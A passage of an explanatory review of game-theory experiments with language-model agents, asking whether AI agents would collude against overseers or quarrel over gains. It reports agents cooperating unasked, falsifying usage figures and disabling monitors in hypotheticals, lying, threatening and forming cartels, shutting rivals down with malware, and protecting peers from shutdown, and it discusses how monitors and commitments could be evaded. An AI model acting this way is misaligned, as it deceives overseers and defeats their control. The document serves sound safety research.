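# Experiments on how language-model agents split resources and form coalitions

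## What the experiments are and what they are asked to show

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Economists have long paid volunteers to play its simplest games in laboratories, and researchers now run many of the same games with AI systems as the players. The systems divide a sum, bargain over a plan, draw on a shared stock or choose allies, and the researchers record who ends up with what. The practical reason is that AI systems increasingly act for people where several parties shape one outcome. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives budget allocation, sharing computing power and negotiating over common resources as examples. One worry is that systems working side by side might join forces against the people in charge of them. Another is that systems with different goals might fight each other over whatever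 there is to gain.

### From a language model to a player

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and continues it piece by piece. A language-model agent is a language model that has a role, a memory and a set of actions, and acts over one or more turns. The memory is usually just a written record of earlier rounds, which ordinary software pastes into the next prompt.

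Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a fishing game with the usual parts of these experiments. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each agent reads that it is a fisherman named, for instance, John, and that its goal is to earn the most income over many months. It also reads that each ton it catches earns $1,000 and that the fish left at the end of a month double in number, up to the lake's limit. The prompt then gives the date, a few dated memories and the task, which is to name a catch between 0 and 100 tons. All five agents choose privately and simultaneously. The model writes its reasoning and then a number, and the software removes the fish from the lake. Afterwards a moderator announces the catches, the agents discuss them in a group chat, and each notes what it needs to remember before the next month starts. A full run lasts twelve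 months, but fishing ends permanently if the stock drops below five tons. Piatti and colleagues ran each simulation five times.

John's dollars exist only as words in the prompt. The model does not change between the first month and the last, so a bad season affects later choices only through the memories. Payoffs in these games influence the model's choices only because of its instructions and whatever tendencies it has from training.

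Researchers repeat their experiments because a model usually picks its words partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so a single result could be a fluke. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran each repeated game 30 times per model under standard conditions and ten more times under each altered condition. Each altered condition changes only one thing, such as the length of the memory, the persona (a short description of the character for the agent to play), or the order in which the prompt lists two actions. A pattern that disappears when the two actions are listed in the opposite order is not good evidence about bargaining.

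### What the researcher decides

Some experiments tell the agents what goal to pursue. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, told each of three representatives to get the best payoff for its own group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), two players describe the same picture and earn more the more alike their descriptions are. The neutral prompt tells each player to maximise its own points over 40 rounds, and another version adds an instruction to put alignment with the partner first. In one variant, Piatti and colleagues told a newcomer to the lake to maximise profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. An agent that takes as much as it can after reading such instructions is following them, so the run measures how well it pursues a selfish goal and is poor evidence on whether it would adopt one unprompted.

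Ali, Bin Tareaf, and Piatti and colleagues all used same-model groups, in which every agent runs on a copy of one model. These groups are cheap to run and easy to compare, but *Cooperation Without Adaptation* points out that in them, an agent that adjusts to the stakes can produce the same record of play as one that follows a fixed rule. To tell the two apart, researchers vary the stakes or pair the agent with scripted partners, which are simple programs that play the same way whatever happens. Groups can also mix models. The experiment in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) had six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which sorted themselves into teams to answer a question. Each episode consisted of one question, and each condition had 400 episodes.

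Some experiments let agents send messages, publicly or privately, and others allow none. In Ali's game, one representative publicly requests a plan, and no one has to honour the request. In Piatti and colleagues' lake game, the moderator can announce each catch or keep it secret. When catches are secret, a fisherman who took 30 tons can claim in the chat to have taken 10.

The number of rounds matters because agents can repay a favour or punish a slight only if there is a later round. Ten rounds give them plenty of chances, but if they know which round is the last, those who think ahead will treat it as a single-round game.

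### Four families of games

Division games are the simplest. In the ultimatum game, as Bin Tareaf ran it, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if it refuses, neither gets anything. A responder interested only in points should accept any positive offer, though people often turn down small ones. Language models' training data includes a great deal about this game, so Bin Tareaf also ran a version with a different fallback, the amount a player receives if no agreement is reached. In that version the responder gets 40 points for refusing, so it should turn down 37 and accept 45. A model that merely repeats the familiar human pattern will wrongly accept 37.

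Bargaining games add a set of plans to choose from and usually more players. In one of Ali's games, the three groups receive 41, 42 and 42 points if talks fail. One plan would give them 77, 33 and 71, and another 57, 47 and 50. The first group's representative makes the only offer and does best under the first plan, which leaves the second group nine points worse off than if talks fail. Under majority rule, the first and third representatives could pass that plan over the second's objection. Ali required all three votes for this set of plans, so the second can block it, and the first has to decide whether to settle for 57.

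The lake is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. With 100 tons of fish in the lake, five fishermen can take 10 each, since the 50 tons left double back to 100. If John takes 30 while the others take 10, he triples his income for the month, but the 30 tons left double to only 60. From then on, the five can take only 6 tons each without shrinking the stock further. If all five take 20, the lake is empty after a month. This is a social dilemma because each fisherman gains in the short term by taking more, but all of them lose if everyone does.

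In coalition games the players also choose whom to deal with. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can form a government, so the party with 2 seats is as useful a partner as either of the large ones. The Shapley value, a standard measure of bargaining position, is calculated here by adding the parties to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often each one turns a losing group into a winning one. The second party to join always does this, and each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The agents in the paper were not language models and learned by trial and reward, but the same rules can be used with language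 models. A proposer names partners and a division of the prize. The game ends if all the partners accept, and a single refusal passes the turn to a new proposer drawn at random.

### Collusion and dispute

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when sellers in a market fix prices. The first of the two worries is about collusion at the expense of an overseer, the person or organisation meant to direct, check and if necessary stop an AI system. This worry is based partly on a real case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated without being asked to. The second worry is about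 conflict, specifically disputes over the spoils.

The same agents can conspire and then quarrel, so a forecast of one does not rule out the other. Suppose that three agents manage a company's computing budget, and that together they file false usage figures which free 100 hours of machine time from the overseer's control. Up to that point their interests agree, because without the false figures there is nothing to share. Once the hours are free, the agents compete for them, because an hour that one agent uses is unavailable to the others. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes a related argument, that collusion and conflict both arise when an action benefits the individual agent, whereas miscoordination is a failure to reach a goal and better standards can often repair it.

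A quarrel over the hours could help the overseer if the agents expect it beforehand, because an agent that foresees being cut out has less reason to join and some reason to report the others. If the quarrel starts only after the hours are gone, it does not bring them back. Some gains also do not have to be divided. For example, if the three agents switch off a monitoring program, it is off for all of them.

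### Three agents and 100 points

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must split 100 points by majority vote. Any two can pass a split, even one that leaves the third with nothing.

Suppose that a split is stable, so that no pair could do better by breaking away. A pair that breaks away controls the whole 100. To have no reason to do so, it must already hold at least 100 between its two members. That gives three conditions, in which a, b and c are the three shares:

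a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100, b + c ≥ 100.

Adding the three inequalities counts each share twice, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, and the shares must total at least 150, but there are only 100 points to divide. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on for itself, so the core of this game is empty. Even an equal split fails, because two agents with 33⅓ points each can drop the third and take 50 each.

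For example, suppose A and B agree to take 50 each. C, who would get nothing under that deal, offers B 60. Then A, now left out, offers C 55.

| Deal | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening deal | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| First counter-offer, from C to B | 0 | 60 | 40 | B and C |
| Second counter-offer, from A to C | 45 | 0 | 55 | A and C |

Each new deal gives both of its supporters more than they had under the previous one. B can now offer A an even split, which raises A from 45 to 50 and B from nothing to 50, and returns the group to the opening deal.

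Which divisions are stable depends on the voting rule. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, shows that in games where a group wins either everything or nothing, the core (the set of stable divisions) is empty exactly when no player has a veto. If some players do have one, the core consists of the divisions that give the others zero. If A alone had a veto, the only stable split would be 100 for A and nothing for B and C. If all three had to agree, every division of the 100 points would be stable, however unfair.

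Deals can still be made when the core is empty. No deal is safe while someone can make another offer, but real experiments stop somewhere. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with a fixed stop. Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote, and each makes one proposal in that order. If all three proposals fail, they get 20, 30 and 50 cents respectively. In the last round Carol needs one more vote, and Alice would accept less than Bob, so Carol gives Alice 20 cents and keeps 80. Bob can foresee this in the second round, so he offers Alice the same 20 cents for her vote and leaves Carol with nothing. Carol can therefore expect nothing if the first proposal fails, which lets Alice open by claiming the whole dollar with Carol's vote. Carol has the best fallback but ends with nothing, purely because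 of the order of play. The argument requires players to reason all the way back from the last round and trust the others to do the same, which is a lot to ask of people and perhaps of language models.

### Promises about future shares

An agent could break the cycle by promising its partner a larger share later in return for loyalty now. Suppose the three agents split a fresh 100 points on each of two days. On the first day, C offers B 60, which A can match only by cutting its own share to 40. A could instead ask B to accept 50 that day and promise to vote for a split that gives B 80 the next day.

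Tomorrow, keeping the promise would leave A with 20 points, while an even split with C would give it 50. B will already have voted and will have nothing left to withhold. An agent in B's position that thinks one step ahead should therefore put little value on A's promise and take C's 60. More days would help, because B could then punish a broken promise by refusing to deal with A again. They would help less if the agents knew which day was last, since no one could punish a promise broken on that day. Agents might keep their word anyway, out of habits from training, and experiments can test whether they do.

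This problem is often left out of coalition theory. Bachrach and colleagues explain that cooperative game theory studies agents who form teams and make enforceable agreements. An agreement is enforceable if something other than the promiser's goodwill prevents or penalises breaking it. If A and B could make their opening deal enforceable, C's offer of 60 would come too late. The division would hold, though it would still favour whoever signed first.

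Economists have also studied which coalitions last when nobody can make binding commitments. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008), a ruling group must be strong enough to beat its challengers, and no part of it can be able to break away and rule alone. Their earlier working paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), found that under majority rule, groups of two almost always fail the second condition but groups of three can meet it. Suppose that three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and that anyone who is expelled loses all say. The 4 and the 5 could expel the 3, but the 5 would then outweigh the 4 and could expel it too, so the 4 does better to refuse. The weaker member of every other pair faces the same danger, so the three stay together because of the same distrust of the next step that made A's promise to B fail.

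Software agents may be able to make promises that others can rely on. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a work of theory, points to cheap devices that already exist: collateral in escrow, bonds that an agent forfeits if it leaves, and agreements that a shared protocol carries out for everyone. In the two-day game, A gains 30 points by breaking its word, so a deposit of more than 30, payable to B if A defects, would make defecting a loss for A. Hammond and colleagues count weak commitment among the causes of failed cooperation, but they also list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks in this area, and a deposit would secure a collusive bargain as well as an honest one. Colluding agents face an extra difficulty because something has to hold the deposit, and if the overseer runs that system, it may be able to see and freeze the deposit.

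## Three readings of the evidence

People who study AI systems disagree about whether colluding agents would trust each other, and so about whether they would need someone to hold a deposit. Some expect the systems to side with each other readily (the "collusion reading"). Others expect them to fail to agree, or to quarrel once there is something to divide (the "conflict reading"). A third group doubts that games played for points in a prompt are good evidence for either forecast (the "sceptical reading"). Some writers supply arguments for more than one reading.

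### The collusion reading

Companies often run many copies of one model, and copies tend to reason alike. Suppose the three agents that filed false usage figures to free 100 hours of machine time are copies of one model. An agent that considers reporting the other two can infer that they are weighing the same question and will probably reach the same answer. So probably either all three will report or all three will keep quiet, which leaves them with the hours, and they don't need to promise each other anything. This argument assumes that an agent treats its copies' choices as tied to its own. An agent that considers only what its own report would change may still report the others if the overseer offers it a large enough reward.

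Copies of a model can also go wrong together without thinking about each other. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that "when one instance becomes misaligned in-context, other instances are likely to follow". An instance is one running copy, and it is misaligned in-context when something in its present situation leads it to pursue what its developers did not want. An idea might spread between agents through their messages, or many agents might meet the same trigger in a place where they all work, such as a company's shared code repository. Neither route requires a plan or a lasting secret goal, so evidence that models lack such goals offers little reassurance about a large group. However, Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who studied the spread of bad ideas between agents, found the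 risk easy to mitigate for now.

Models also already help each other without being told to. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the July 2026 case with colleagues from METR and Redwood Research, was surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that run without the company's knowledge. She conjectures that such a group could then draw in newer and more capable models.

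How far this helpfulness extends depends on its cause. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes one important cause was training in which agents work as assistants under a coordinating agent. If that explains most of it, developers can change the training. Anderson would worry more if agents had learned cooperation as a generally useful strategy. The behaviour is not limited to one company. Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though Anderson considers that case less serious.

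Systems with different goals might still unite against a common obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of this view, argues that if twenty very capable systems would all do better by cooperating, people should not count on having set things up so that they won't. Suppose two systems each value control of some prize at 1 and everything else at 0. If they quarrel and people switch both off, each gets 0. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for the prize, each gets 0.5 on average. The coin toss is no better than being switched off only if each system counts the other's win as a loss of its own. If the other's win is worth −1, for example, the toss is worth 0 on average.

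The overseer could also be an ally. In the game with 100 points and majority rule, C broke up the deal between A and B by offering B 60, and an overseer with something to offer could do the same. Yudkowsky replies that very capable systems could predict one another well enough to cooperate on condition that the others do, but people could not predict the systems well enough to join in. His argument concerns systems far more capable than those in the games. The nearest laboratory test is to give an agent a good reason to report its partners and see whether it does.

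Anderson also argues that groups of agents will tend to form around ambitious goals, and he says this argument loosely follows one by Hu and Mallen. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck working alone and look for help. Within a group, the members with the largest aims have the most reason to recruit others to those aims. He adds that when a company breaks up some groups and misses others, the persistent and well-hidden ones remain. He calls the evidence from July mixed because the agents kept to the narrow goal of beating their evaluation.

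### The conflict reading

One reading is that coalitions of agents will break down because the agents differ. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler asks what would make collusion "a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI". He argues, adapting his technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, that collusion becomes harder as the number of parties grows and as their histories and objectives diverge. It is harder still if one defector can spoil the scheme, if the parties can communicate only through narrow channels, and if each makes a single decision knowing little about the others. A developer could create these conditions by having several different models propose answers to a question and others check the answers for errors, so that one honest critic could expose a false answer.

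The number of critics matters much less if they are copies. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 20% chance of exposing a given deception. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80%, the same as with a single critic. Drexler accepts that a developer may have to treat several copies as one source of information. For similar reasons, Anderson wants the models that monitor agents to come from a different family than the agents.

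Drexler argues that people can build arrangements in which collusion between AI systems fails, which is a narrower claim than a prediction that the systems will quarrel. He has in mind systems that answer questions, which are easier to isolate than agents working on a company's network. Critics have pointed out that communication between models on the internet is hard to limit, and that language models share a great deal of knowledge because they learn from much the same text. He replies that these objections show only that some arrangements would fail. The July case poses one difficulty for his argument, because the agents found a way to communicate even though the evaluation's designers intended them to work in isolation.

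Anderson also describes direct evidence of AI systems fighting. In an experiment, Anthropic put Claude agents with slightly different goals into a shared codebase. For example, some had to convert it to one programming language and others to another. The agents tried to stop and shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware. They were all Claude agents, so a common origin evidently does not guarantee solidarity. But the researchers had assigned the incompatible goals, so the result mostly shows how far agents will go to finish an assigned task.

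In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either. Since cartels are a form of collusion, the same training produced both collusion and conflict. Anderson therefore warns developers not to "over-anchor on collusion". Training agents to work smoothly together may make them defer to a group that is doing harm. If they are trained to resist other agents' influence, they may hold to their own goals so firmly that people also find them hard to correct.

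### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

The most developed theory of why rivals fight comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when fighting is costly. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them 10. Each then expects 40 from a fight, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40. More generally, if p is A's chance of winning a prize of size 1, and the costs are c_A and c_B, A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any division that leaves A less than p + c_B. Because fighting is costly, p + c_B is always larger than p − c_A. This part of the theory favours the collusion reading, because it implies that two rational rivals usually have a deal available.

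Fearon gives two main reasons why two sides may fight even when both would prefer a certain bargain. One is that each side knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has an incentive to exaggerate them. In 1904, for example, Japan knew more than Russia about the quality of the Japanese forces, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The other reason is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would later have an incentive to break the bargain.

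The clearest case is a shift in the balance of power. Suppose agents A and B have 100 hours of machine time to divide on each of three days. Either can start a fight, say by trying to lock the other out. Each side loses 10 hours in a fight, and the winner gets all the machine time from then on. On the first day each has a 50% chance of winning, but from the second day A's chance will be 90%.

If A and B fight on the first day, each expects half of the 300 hours minus the 10 lost by fighting, which is 140. Both would prefer an even split on all three days, which would give each of them 150. But by the second day, a fight over the remaining 200 hours would be worth only 10 to B (a tenth of 200, minus the 10 lost by fighting), so A would have no reason to leave B more than that. Even if A gave B all of the first day's 100 hours, B would end up with only 110, so B fights on the first day instead.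 A would gladly promise to keep splitting evenly, but B knows that A could gain 90 hours by breaking that promise on the second day.

Fearon's model has no last day. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning now, p₂ its higher chance from the next period on, and c the cost of fighting to B, measured against a prize of 1 per period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. B attacks at once if

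δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.9, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.005, so B attacks. It does so because it would have to accept worse peace terms once A is stronger, not because it has misjudged A or expects A to attack later. The problem would therefore remain even if AI systems could read each other's intentions perfectly, unless they could also bind themselves to how they will act later.

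The advantage of striking first creates another version of the problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 70 minus 10, or 60, to either side. Each would need at least 60 to keep the peace, but there are only 100 points to share.

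The prize may itself be a source of power. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Computing power could work the same way among AI systems, since an agent with more of it can run more copies of itself. But Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only when the two sides cannot divide and trade the prize in pieces small enough to keep each side's odds of winning steady. Machine time is easy to divide this way, so a dispute over something harder to divide, such as control of the only administrator account, would fit the theory better.

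Fearon gives less weight to prizes that cannot be divided, because rivals can take turns, draw lots or compensate each other. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that such cases "should really be seen as commitment problems". Two sides can agree to toss a coin for an indivisible prize, but the loser has to be willing to accept the result.

All of this theory is about states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* discusses AI only as something that states compete over. Extending the theory to AI systems that divide a prize among themselves is plausible to the extent that nobody can enforce their agreements. The overseer is often the closest thing these systems have to an enforcer, so if they escaped its control, they might also lose their best means of holding one another to a deal, unless they could run a secure escrow system of their own.

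### The sceptical reading

Language models have probably been trained on descriptions of many of the games that researchers give them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make this objection to an experiment with the naming game. In that game, software pairs agents at random, and each agent picks a word from a short list. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't. In the experiment, whole populations settled on one word without anyone directing them, and the experimenters presented this as a convention forming spontaneously.

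Barrie and Törnberg described the same game to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the players would converge. The apparent convention could therefore be "the model reflecting its training data back at us", and the record of play alone cannot rule this out. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with strange symbols would help, since a model can still recognise its structure. A wholly new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would also need to be able to learn something worthwhile from it.

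Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the experiments, reply in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising the game does not explain what the populations did. When asked whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. If each pair had kept its first successful word, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed. Small groups of agents committed to a new word could also overturn an established one, whereas a player following the textbook strategy would have kept the established word. In populations of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model, agents sometimes abandoned an agreed word even without a committed group.

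The reply is persuasive about how populations change over time, but Flint Ashery and colleagues concede more about division games. In informal tests in early 2024, most models generated explanations that attributed their ultimatum game choices to the existing literature. Such explanations are weak evidence, but copying is more plausible in the ultimatum game, which has a famous human pattern, than in the naming game, which has no famous winning word. Using a different fallback, as Bin Tareaf does, is one way to avoid this problem.

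How much prior knowledge matters also depends on the purpose of the study. If a researcher uses models to stand in for people, the researcher learns nothing new from a model that recites published findings. Prior knowledge matters less if the aim is to learn how AI agents themselves bargain, because an agent that has absorbed the bargaining literature may well follow it in a real negotiation too. Barrie and Törnberg mention that economics students, similarly, reach the outcomes predicted by economic theory more often than other people do. It is unclear, though, whether an agent would draw on the same literature in a real dispute over machine time that is buried in program code and log files.

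Another complaint is weak testing. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used groups of language-model agents to simulate human behaviour. In 22 of them, the only main check was subjective, such as whether the behaviour looked believable to the researchers, hired raters or another language model. Most relied on a single run, and none systematically varied the settings to show which assumptions drove the results. The journal version is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) continues the dispute.

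Larooij and Törnberg left out studies that did not try to resemble human behaviour, so their figures do not describe experiments on AI agents acting as themselves. Some of those experiments do better, since Piatti and colleagues repeated their runs and Bin Tareaf also varied the prompts. But Larooij and Törnberg's standard, that a simulation must be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose, still applies. A simulation used to forecast the behaviour of deployed agents would have to match how they behave when they have real tools and real work to finish, but its agents would not need to sound human. The sceptical reading does not imply that deployed agents are safe, because on that reading the games are poor evidence about collusion either way.

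### Five questions on which the readings part

These writers do not set out predictions for the games, but their arguments imply different answers to five questions.

| Question | Collusion reading | Conflict reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents hold steady preferences over their share? | Only weakly; they give up points to help a peer or the group | Yes; they want more, and press harder as the stakes rise | No; they copy familiar human patterns and shift with the wording |
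| Can several agents reach a deal and keep it? | Yes, especially copies, and without enforcement | Often not; partners switch to better offers and break promises when power shifts | It depends on the prompt, the model and the number of rounds |
| Do agents restrain themselves over a shared resource? | Yes, for the good of their own group | Only while someone can punish overuse | Yes, when the game resembles one in the training data |
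| Do agents side with AI systems against people? | Yes, unasked and even at a cost to themselves | Only while it pays; a good enough offer turns them | In some staged scenarios, depending on how the researcher describes them |
| Do results carry over from game to deployment? | Yes, and real agents may cooperate more, with shared training and more ways to communicate | Yes, where goals really conflict and nobody enforces agreements | Not without a direct comparison |

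Some results fit more than one reading. If three copies of a model divide 100 points evenly, they may be favouring each other or repeating the best-known fair answer in the literature. Researchers can separate these explanations by mixing different models, by giving the agents unequal fallbacks so that an even split is no longer the obvious choice, or by disguising the game as an ordinary work task.

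Restraint in the lake game is also ambiguous. Agents playing fishermen who each limit their catch to 10 tons preserve the stock, as their employers would want. But sellers in a price-fixing cartel need much the same discipline, since each must give up a quick gain for the sake of the group. An agent that does well in the lake game may therefore also be good at collusion, which would concern an overseer.

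Peer-preservation experiments test whether a model will side with another model against people by protecting it from being shut down. If it does, that result alone doesn't show whether the collusion reading or the conflict reading is right, because the model may give up nothing by protecting its peer. Researchers could distinguish the two by offering the model a growing reward for reporting its peer. If the conflict reading is right, reports should become more common as the reward rises. If the collusion reading is right, many models should refuse even a large reward. If the sceptical reading is right, rewording the scenario should change the answers as much as the reward does.

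To learn whether agents behave in real work as they do in games, researchers would have to compare the same agents in both settings, without the agents knowing that their real work is being evaluated. Running more games of the same kind, however carefully, cannot settle the question.

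## Division games: do agents hold steady preferences over their share?

Suppose an overseer offers one of three colluding agents a reward for reporting the other two. The offer can work only if the agent compares the reward with the share it would get by keeping quiet. An agent that does this reliably has what economists call a preference. It ranks outcomes in a consistent order, so its choices depend on the outcomes and not on how they are worded. Division games are the simplest way to test for a preference, because the responder in an ultimatum game chooses once between two known amounts.

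The benchmark for agents is how people play these games. Bin Tareaf draws on reviews of many experiments to report that people in the ultimatum game offer 40% of the sum on average and reject 16% of offers. In the dictator game, where one player divides the sum and the other has no say, people give away 28% on average. People seem to offer more when the other player can refuse, so part of an ultimatum offer is probably caution rather than generosity.

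### Putting a number on fairness

To describe people who refuse low offers, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 in which unequal splits cost a player some satisfaction. If x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's, the player's satisfaction, or utility, is

U = x − α(y − x) if the player gets less than the other,

U = x − β(x − y) if the player gets at least as much.

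The number α measures how much the player minds each point it is behind, and β how much it minds each point it is ahead.

A responder with α = 0.8 refuses an offer of 25 points out of 100. Accepting would leave it 50 points behind, which is worth 25 − 0.8 × 50 = −15, while refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0. It accepts an offer of 35, which is worth 35 − 0.8 × 30 = 11. In general, it accepts anything above 100α/(1 + 2α), or about 31 points here. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, give 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical human range for α, which puts the threshold between 27 and 33 points.

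The second penalty affects whoever divides the sum. If nobody can refuse, keeping one more point widens the divider's lead by two, which adds 2β to the penalty. The divider should keep everything if β is below 0.5 and split evenly if β is above 0.5. Typical human values are 0.2 to 0.3, so the formula predicts that a typical person gives nothing in the dictator game. People give 28% on average, so the formula is only a rough guide.

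Published estimates for language models are scarce. Corazzini and colleagues had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play both roles with sums of 2 to 10 units, repeating each set-up 100 times. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. The researchers estimated its aversion to being behind (α) at 0.454 and its aversion to being ahead (β) at 0.542, whereas people usually mind being behind more. When the prompt gave the players male or female identities, average offers stayed between 46% and 48% of the sum.

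Both estimates deserve some doubt. Under the formula, a responder would accept 1 unit out of 10, which leaves it 8 behind, only if α is at most 1/8. The higher estimate probably comes from the smaller sums, where a single unit is already a large share. The estimate of β relies on average offers, but a proposer might offer half just to avoid a refusal. It is safer to report that Gemma offered about half and accepted nearly anything.

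Other models are much stricter. In *Outraged AI*, a 2025 experiment on punishing unfair splits of 30 units, GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished more often than people did. Punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 splits, then stayed about level up to 20:10. How much they had to give up to punish also affected the models less than it affected people. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, resentment should be five times as great at 20:10 as at 16:14, because the gap is five times as wide. The pattern looks more like the result of a rule that only equal splits are fair.

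### A guaranteed 40 points for refusing

The most direct test of whether a model weighs its options comes from SILICA, the benchmark that Bin Tareaf published in August 2026. He ran twelve open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, on a single consumer graphics card. The full record has 9,115 runs of five games:

- a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect
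- a public goods game, in which four players pay into a pot that benefits them all
- a set of bargaining games that includes the ultimatum and dictator games
- a game of guessing how many steps ahead the other player thinks
- the naming game, in which agents try to settle on a shared word

In the ordinary ultimatum game, seven of the twelve models offered between 47% and 51% of the sum on average. Three offered about a fifth, and one offered 60%. Only Qwen2.5-14B, which offered 40%, came within 5 percentage points of the human mean, the margin Bin Tareaf had set in advance for a match. None of the models matched people in the dictator game.

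He also tested the models as responders, because offers alone do not show how a model responds to incentives. Each received offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each level. In one version a responder who refused got nothing, and in the other it got a guaranteed 40 points. He fixed the offers because each model played against itself in the original design, and seven of the nine never received an offer between 30 and 40.

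A responder guaranteed 40 points for refusing loses 10 points if it accepts 30. But refusing 30 is weak evidence that it compared the offer with the guarantee, because people often refuse less than a third of the sum even when they get nothing for refusing, and a model could repeat that habit. Offers of 33 and 37 can reveal such a model, because it would accept them even though it would get more by refusing.

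| When refusing began to pay 40, the model's threshold... | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| went where the payoffs required | 1 | R1-Distill refused offers of 10 to 37 in over 95% of games and accepted 40 and above |
| rose part of the way | 2 | Qwen3-14B went from 25 to 33 |
| moved the wrong way | 2 | Qwen2.5-14B went from 33 down to 10 |
| stayed where it was | 3 | |
| appeared for the first time, near the human value | 1 | Qwen3-32B refused 30 but accepted 33 and 37 |
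| did not exist | 3 | Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions |

Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers it received, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where refusing never earns more than accepting. An average rejection rate can make such behaviour look sensible. With 40 points guaranteed, a model that refuses every offer chooses correctly on six of the nine levels without using the payoffs.

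Bin Tareaf concludes that only R1-Distill, the one model in the group specially trained in step-by-step reasoning, shows anything like a preference over outcomes. That may be slightly too strict, because his test treats the selfish threshold as the correct one. If refusing gives the responder 40 and the proposer nothing, a player who dislikes being ahead will value the 40 points less. With the values estimated for Gemma-7B, refusing is worth 40 − 0.542 × 40, or about 18, while accepting 37 is worth 37 − 0.454 × 26, or about 25, so such a player would accept 37. Its threshold would rise from about 24 in the ordinary game to about 33 in the altered one, which is close to what Qwen3-14B did.

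The match could easily be a coincidence, and nobody has fitted the formula to Qwen3-14B. But the match does mean that a threshold near a third doesn't prove memorisation. The formula doesn't explain the models that never had a threshold, or those whose thresholds fell, because in the formula a better fallback never lowers a responder's threshold unless β is above 1.

The 40 points are similar to the overseer's reward for leaving a colluding group, and most of these models responded to them badly or not at all. If colluding agents behaved like Qwen3-8B, a larger reward would not reliably break up the group. This would not mean the agents were loyal to each other, since Qwen3-8B accepted bad deals without any sign of weighing the alternative.

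### When only the wording changes

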